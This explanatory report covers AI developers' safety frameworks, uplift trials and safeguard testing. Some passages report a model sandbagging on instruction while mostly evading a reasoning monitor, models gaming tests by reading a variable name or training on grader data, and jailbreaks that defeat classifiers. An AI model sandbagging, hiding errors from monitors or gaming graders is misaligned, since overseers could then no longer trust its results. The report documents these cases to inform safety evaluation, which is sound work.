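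The current policy mostly does the opposite, committing Anthropic to do more in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing models that could automate research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

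The promises to delay may rarely apply. Anthropic admits it will often know too little about competitors to tell whether the conditions for delay are met. If even one leading competitor has weak safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead, neither promise requires it to delay.

### Anthropic's move away from fixed safety levels

These promises date from February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced much of its policy. Under the earlier versions, a model that reached a given level of ability needed a specified set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, mainly because of chemical and biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined and planned to define them later.

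One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

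Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly. It had hoped that a company whose model crossed a threshold could use the evidence to persuade others to act, but ambiguous results made this difficult, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also argued that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing RAND's conclusion that the top level of RAND's security scale is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

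Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It chose not to define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, which it said would defeat their purpose. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained a risk, and its recommendations no longer include a fixed list of safeguards. For its own work, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and it explains its decisions in its risk reports.

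Williams and Freund are most concerned that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. They argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A report that admits a high risk would attract less attention than a pause, and other companies may use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

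They nevertheless became more positive about the new policy after studying it. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic didn't weaken its existing protections, and its risk reports now explain decisions about some models it uses only internally.

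Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests is a good reason not to treat a single score as decisive, but a weaker reason to drop a binding promise, because the company had already dealt with ambiguity by applying safeguards as a precaution. The decision to drop the promise depends much more on the claim that pausing alone would leave less careful companies in the lead, so people who doubt that claim have little reason to accept the change.

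The new approach also depends more on who judges the arguments. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision in most cases. Outside review is mandatory when a report covers models able to automate AI research and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

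Anthropic has since amended some of these rules. In April 2026 it clarified that it might still consider a pause in situations its policy didn't list, and it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Since July it has had to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI still uses fixed levels but has announced that it will revise them. On August 18, 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face and the first warning about Astra, it said it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. It plans to combine safeguards for training and deployment and to better account for what future models can do and where they operate.

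*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible for the breach. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's High thresholds require security during development but require safeguards against misuse only before external release, which is too late if a model can cause serious harm during testing.

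It is also unclear who is responsible for this work at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI has published parts of its new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify these practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, covers safeguards from early research to public release.

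As of early December 2026, the latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was version 2, from April 2025. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated it.

As a result, OpenAI had to work out what the Critical level required while it was already developing a Critical model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which carried the first warning about Astra on August 7, listed stricter security controls and said OpenAI was pausing only the work that didn't yet meet them. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards and so didn't need the complete halt that version 2 otherwise requires. A critic could reply that a company shouldn't be able to meet such a condition by writing the standard on the day it needs it.

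## Testing how much a model would help a malicious user

A capability threshold describes what people could do with a model, so developers need evidence about people as well as models. This evidence can be slow and expensive to collect. A laboratory trial with volunteers takes months, whereas a developer can give every new version of a model the same set of questions. Most testing therefore relies on question sets, expert red-teaming and automated task environments, which are cheaper. Controlled trials, which compare people with and without the model, are rarer.

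### Question sets

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, has a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 55.8%.

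OpenAI uses four question sets to judge whether a model could teach a novice practical laboratory skills. It compares the model's scores with experts' scores, usually at the 80th percentile.

| Question set | Questions | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
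| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether a model passes the expert mark can depend on how the developer counts refusals. Astra's score on hands-on knowledge corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60. It refused or only partly answered about 16 more, and OpenAI counts these as correct to get an upper limit on the model's ability. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculations, which here would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Astra passes by either method but fails if refusals count as wrong.

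OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four marks and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. It also said that two of the test sets may be saturated, meaning models now score so well on them that further progress is hard to measure.

Question sets are most useful when a model does badly, because a model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment. A high score is harder to interpret because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The questions also can't test whether someone has the manual skill to follow good advice.

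### Testing models without refusals

A model that refuses a harmful request may still have dangerous knowledge. An attacker might bypass the refusal training, or steal the model and undo that training. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. Trials with people take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version made from an earlier stage of training. It used the automated tests to check that this version was about as capable as the released model.

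Measuring a model's ability separately from its safeguards also makes sense when a developer releases the model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Helpful-only versions do not always score higher than ordinary ones. OpenAI found that the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. Developers therefore have reason to test both.

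Removing refusals also doesn't prevent *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, which makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe.

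### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to red-team Mythos Preview on everything from the first idea for a biological weapon to its use. They rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist.

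The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of the abilities in its threshold for known weapons. For novel weapons, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and the model fell well short of that mark.

The experts also described faults that a score would not reveal. The model could condense weeks of reading into one session, but it tended to suggest complicated plans over simple ones, expressed guesses as confidently as established facts, and often failed to challenge a user's mistaken assumptions. Several experts thought it helped most in the fields they knew least, but one warned that this might be partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. A novice would have the same trouble in every field.

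The main weakness of red-teaming is its lack of a comparison group. Each expert has to imagine what an attacker could have done without the model, so a rating of 2 is an informed opinion about uplift rather than a measurement. The number of experts can also be very small. Anthropic relied on two for chemical weapons.

### Automated task environments

In an automated task environment, a model uses software tools to work through a long task on its own, and the developer scores the result. Anthropic uses two such tasks on acquiring and producing a dangerous virus, with a threshold of 0.80 for notable ability. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. The two models fall on opposite sides of the threshold on the first task, but the 0.02 gap between them probably reflects little difference in danger.

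OpenAI uses harder tasks to look for signs that a model could help experts design new biological threats. In these tasks, the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tasks, and OpenAI decided not to treat it as Critical in biology. But OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and says most of them were difficult to set. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Scoring below them is therefore only modest evidence that the model is safe.

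Models can also raise their scores by finding shortcuts. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because some unfinished versions of its models had used the name of a variable to work out how many correct answers to look for. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts from its final scores. Developers need to read records of what a model did, because the score alone may not show whether the model has the skill being tested.

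These environments are most informative when the harm would happen on a computer, as with hacking. They are less informative in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomised controlled trial measures uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers, most of whom work at Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

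Seventy-seven of the participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. The participants received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks used non-pathogenic materials but tested skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four participants with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%).

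Other results were more favourable to the models. The group with access had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for having tested several outcomes, so this result could be due to chance. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of the steps were reached by more people with the models than without them.

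The participants' behaviour suggests why the models didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. On the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People who used them requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks they came to see the models as less useful, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

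The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders, who advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### How large an effect the laboratory trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without the models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people completed the tasks, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect.

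The model group could have completed the tasks at more than twice the internet group's rate without the trial finding a significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The published counts give five completions in the internet group, so the model group would have needed 13 out of 77, a rate of 16.9%, or about 2.6 times the internet group's. On the test that Hong and colleagues used, 13 completions give a probability of about 4.1%, while 12 give about 6.4%.

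Hong and colleagues also estimated the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect. If access to the models had raised the true completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For an increase to 17.4%, the chance would have been about 73%. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase.

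The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's completion rate. The data are therefore compatible with the models considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them. If 1,000 similar novices tried the same tasks, about 66 would succeed with only the internet, and at the upper end of the interval about 172 would succeed with the models.

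Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks for more precision. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, both analyses suggest that models from mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as successful in the laboratory.

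### A trial of novices on written and computer tasks

Novices benefited much more from models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. The researchers tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems that they could answer in writing or on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them completed one long task either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex problems.

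People with access to the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is generally better than an expert.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices weren't getting the best help the models could give. Testing a model alone on a set of questions can therefore overstate how much it would help a novice, while a trial with inexperienced users can understate how much it would help a more practised attacker.

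The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were using AI, which could have affected their effort, and some had worked on evaluating language models. A few found questions from two of the public sets online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one set and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

### Trials in developers' system cards

Anthropic's 2025 trials also focused on planning. Zhang and colleagues report that tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. They say this contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

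In 2026, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could help biologists write a complete laboratory procedure for producing a known virus. The biologists had PhD-level training but no experience with biological weapons or defence, and they had 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 possible critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

The 12 people using a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical errors. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical errors notable.

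Results for earlier models show how noisy such small trials can be. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, while ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. This doesn't necessarily mean Opus 4.6 was less helpful, because its users had three days to complete their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

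| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Accuracy on written and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Anthropic, virus procedure | 12 biologists using Mythos Preview | 6 with internet only, 10 with Opus 4.6 | Critical errors, out of 18 | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
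| Anthropic, attack plan | 10 biologists using Mythos Preview | Results from earlier models | Expert ratings | No plan both greatly improved and likely to succeed |

### Why the trials seem to disagree

Participants in both studies of novices could use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

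The kind of task is a better explanation. A chatbot can supply much of what someone needs to answer a written question, but someone in a laboratory must also keep samples uncontaminated and recognise when cells look unhealthy. The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy across many problems, so a modest improvement could show up. Hong and colleagues counted participants as successful only if they completed all three core tasks, so someone who finished two counted the same as someone who finished none.

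The results are therefore compatible. Models from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' answers to difficult biology questions, but probably helped them much less with physical work. Which finding matters more depends on the threat model. Laboratory skill may be the main obstacle for an untrained person working alone, while a team that already has skilled technicians might benefit more from help with planning.

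The age of the models matters when applying these results to current ones. Scores on SecureBio's virology questions rose from 48.3% with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 57.4% with its Mythos Preview, and both models came out after the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill in using them are all improving. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

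### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly than help with weapons, because they can safely let a model try to change someone's mind. Hong and colleagues list political persuasion among the subjects where randomised trials of AI have already been highly informative.

Even so, a trial in which a model changed many people's opinions would not show that it could cause severe harm. Outside the trial, a propagandist would first have to get people to talk to the model. Uplift also depends on what the propagandist could already do, so a campaign that can afford professional canvassers would gain less from a model than one that can't.

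### How OpenAI came to designate Astra as Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement gave no scores. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were already public, so it may have encountered them in training. In one case, OpenAI found that the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used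 that.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

Even this test mostly started from known flaws, while the Critical threshold concerns whether a model can find new ones in well-protected systems. So OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra could use standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents.

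Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to try again on the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (those with the strongest protections). OpenAI's tests show that Astra can sometimes break into well-protected systems, while Irregular's suggest that it can't do so reliably. The results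 may differ because Irregular defined "hardened" differently or gave the model less time than OpenAI did.

Hacking tests can provide stronger evidence than biological ones because testers can let a model attempt a real attack on isolated computers. One success proves that the model is capable of that attack. In biology, testers have to infer the danger from harmless substitutes and written plans.

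### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

If a framework requires stronger safeguards only after tests prove that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can keep its existing safeguards while the evidence is unclear. Under the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra on August 7, by contrast, uncertainty was enough to trigger stricter controls, and OpenAI had to show that it could safely relax them.

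OpenAI follows the same principle when its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm.

The laboratory trial shows that the burden of proof can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a rule required proof that models help novices, the models from mid-2025 would have stayed below the threshold, because the main result was not significant. The same models would have crossed it if developers had to rule out a doubling of novices' success, because the confidence interval extends to 2.62.

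The case for the stricter rule is that a missed danger could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, while a false alarm can delay a model and interrupt legitimate work. Further testing of Astra confirmed the initial suspicion within a month, but one case doesn't show how often the rule would cause unnecessary delays.

The standard becomes less useful when models become too capable for the available tests, because a developer may then be unable to rule anything out. Anthropic reported this problem with Mythos Preview, which had saturated many of the company's most concrete tests. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway. For novel weapons, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of weaknesses in the model's scientific reasoning and judgement.

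A drafter can make the standard more precise by stating how large an effect the developer must rule out, and with what confidence. For the models they tested, Hong and colleagues' main result rules out a threefold increase in novices' success at 95% confidence, but not a twofold increase. If the limit is set in advance, a developer can also work out how many participants it needs before spending months on a trial.

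## Testing the safeguards and judging the remaining risk

Developers test what a model could do for a malicious user, and they also test the safeguards meant to stop that user. They want to know how much effort a determined user needs to get harmful help, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

### Red-teaming with paid crowds

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic published an early large study of this kind, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in 2022. They paid 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with language models and try to get harmful replies, and collected 38,961 attacks. The models came in three sizes and four types: one with no safety measures, one given written instructions to behave well, one that produced several replies and kept the least harmful, and one trained on human ratings. Only the type trained on human ratings became harder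 to attack at larger sizes.

The study also ran into two problems that still affect this work. The models that kept their least harmful reply resisted attacks best, but often by giving evasive answers, which made them less useful. And when reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

Crowdworkers are good at finding a wide range of failures, but few could judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone cause harm. For the most severe harms, developers now tend to use specialists, give them more time and pay for results. They also set a separate target for each policy category, because an average can hide a weak area, as happened with phishing in the AIR-Bench tests.

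### What the measures mean

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that succeed. A low share can be falsely reassuring, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, independently of the others, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

One harmful answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, because a novice would need correct answers to many questions over a long project. Testers therefore look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. They also record how long skilled people take to find one, since a safeguard that takes an expert weeks to bypass will stop many attackers who could get past one that takes ten minutes.

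The burden on honest users is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refuse. Even a small share can affect many people, since a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests would wrongly block 10,000 out of every 10 million.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic says its earlier policy's requirements pushed it to develop its classifiers (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

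That prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protection raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the two challenges tested different versions, they don't show that the larger crowd alone explains the different outcome. But they do show that a result like "nobody succeeded in 3,000 hours" applies only to the people who took part and the system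 they attacked.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a design that used less computing power and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

The 2025 results also matter for policy, because Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". That gives outsiders a fixed minimum, but they would need comparable tests of each new version to check whether Anthropic meets it.

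An average refusal rate can also hide how heavily a safeguard affects particular professions. Most people never ask a chatbot about virology, so a filter could block nearly every virologist and hardly change the overall rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Claude Fable 5 passes requests the company considers dual-use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, to the weaker Opus 5. As a result, Anthropic says, Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company plans to give vetted biologists separate access. Developers that publish a refusal rate should therefore also report it separately for the professions most likely to be affected.

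### Government testers and restricted access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards for several developers. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

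A framework that required safeguards nobody could defeat would have ruled out every system the Institute tested. The increase from minutes to hours in the time experts needed to defeat the safeguards is real progress, although seven hours of an expert's time is not much for a well-funded group. The experts also had skills that most criminals lack, so their times don't predict how long an ordinary attacker would need.

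Institute researchers reported in 2026 that an automated attack had also defeated classifiers protecting leading models. The attack set off many warnings before it succeeded. A developer that checked each request separately could miss it, but one that monitored the whole account would have a good chance of noticing. Classifier tests can therefore underrate a developer's defences if they ignore account monitoring, or overrate them if they assume that monitoring is perfect.

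OpenAI treated Astra's robustness against cyber abuse as separate from the model's capabilities. It also relied on the restricted access described in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attack the safeguards protecting the strongest abilities. It also makes the vetting process a safeguard. If a criminal passes vetting, good results from testing the public version do not protect against misuse. Few published red-teaming results cover vetting failures, because testers usually start with an account and try to get past the filters.

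### Twenty models against ten policies

Testing models with a standard set of requests costs much less than hiring expert attackers, and it lets outsiders compare models. But the scores depend heavily on how the policy and the grader are written. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) is a good example. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the testing tool used in the study.

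Contreras wrote ten short policies, drawing on research, developers' usage policies and laws such as the EU's AI Act. The tool turned each policy into 25 test prompts, and Contreras gave all 250 to 20 models in May and June 2025. An AI grader then marked each of the 5,000 responses as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy.

The average score was 73.2%, and models ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Scores differed more between policies than between models.

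| Policy | Average share of safe responses | Wording that affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | Allows a model to state its uncertainty or decline |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | Names phishing, scams, fraud and manipulation |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | Forbids answers even to jokes, fiction and hypotheticals |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | Requires a clear disclaimer |
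| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | Forbids content falsely attributed to real people |

The lowest score may overstate how seriously the industry is failing, because the policy forbids impersonating anyone without "explicit, verifiable consent" and makes no exception for parody. A model therefore fails if it writes an obviously satirical speech for a politician. Google's usage policy would probably allow the same speech, because it forbids impersonation only when someone intends to deceive. Contreras calls the low score a critical vulnerability but acknowledges that developers may regard imitations of public figures as creative or satirical.

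Similarly, the same financial advice can pass with a disclaimer and fail without one. That may be a reasonable rule for a bank's chatbot, but it has little to do with malicious use. An average of all ten scores, used to judge resistance to misuse, would partly measure how often a model adds a warning.

The grader creates further uncertainty. A second AI system checked whether the grader had applied each policy consistently, and Contreras dropped 24 prompts that failed the check. Five came from the policy on professional advice and none came from the policies on malicious use or illegal activities, which suggests that concrete rules are easier to apply consistently. One discarded prompt was a request for the exact text of *War and Peace*. The policy forbids copying copyrighted material, but Tolstoy's original is out of copyright while a recent translation may not be, so the correct grade depends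 on which text the model supplies.

Dropping such prompts makes the scores more consistent, but it also removes the cases a real reviewer would find hardest. It leaves 20 to 25 prompts for each policy. With 22 prompts on privacy and impersonation, one changed answer moves a model's score by about 4.5 percentage points. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models, so the ranking deserves little weight.

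A human rater assessed 226 responses without seeing the grader's marks and agreed with the grader on 93% of them (a kappa of 0.85). The rater considered 80 of the responses unsafe. The published rates imply that the grader missed about seven of these and flagged about nine that the rater considered safe. This is good agreement, but it shows only that the grader and one person interpreted the policies similarly, not that the policies correctly separated safe responses from unsafe ones.

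The tool's prompts are also fairly mild. One asks whether vaccines cause autism, as a worried parent might. A score of 91.8% on malicious use therefore describes how models respond to single, direct requests, and doesn't show what would happen if a fraudster spent a week looking for a way around the refusals.

### From test results to remaining risk

After testing, a developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that neither using their products nor stealing the model will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. The argument has to cover every way people could get the model's help, not just the public chatbot.

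In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company breaks the risk of misalignment into parts that can also be used for misuse:

remaining risk = probability of the event × expected harm if it happens × share of that harm left after safeguards

Safeguard tests inform only the last term. The first depends on how many people want to cause the harm and could reach the model, and the second depends partly on how much the model would help them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally appreciative commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this kind of formula as true by definition but questions its practical use because nobody knows how to measure the terms. That objection is fair if someone expects a precise answer, but the formula is still useful for finding which assumption matters most.

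For example, suppose that safeguards stop 99% of the serious attempts that meet them. If every attempt meets them, 1% get through. If one attempt in a hundred instead arrives by a route with no safeguards, about 2% get through, even though the classifiers work as well as before. Half of those successful attempts never meet the classifiers, so improving the classifiers can't stop them.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, one attack in a thousand would pass all three. The share would be much higher if one mistake could switch off several layers at once.

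The argument also deliberately excludes some threats. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic says that its standard does not require strong assurance against certain threats it considers less likely, though it is uncertain about their relative likelihood. It also warns that the safeguards may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt. A judgement of remaining risk should therefore state when it was made and which threats it excludes.

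### The August 2026 Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's August report, which covers developments up to July 15, 2026, rates none of its four main risks above "low". For known chemical and biological weapons, its argument relies on classifiers and other safeguards, because Anthropic can no longer confidently say that its models lack the dangerous abilities.

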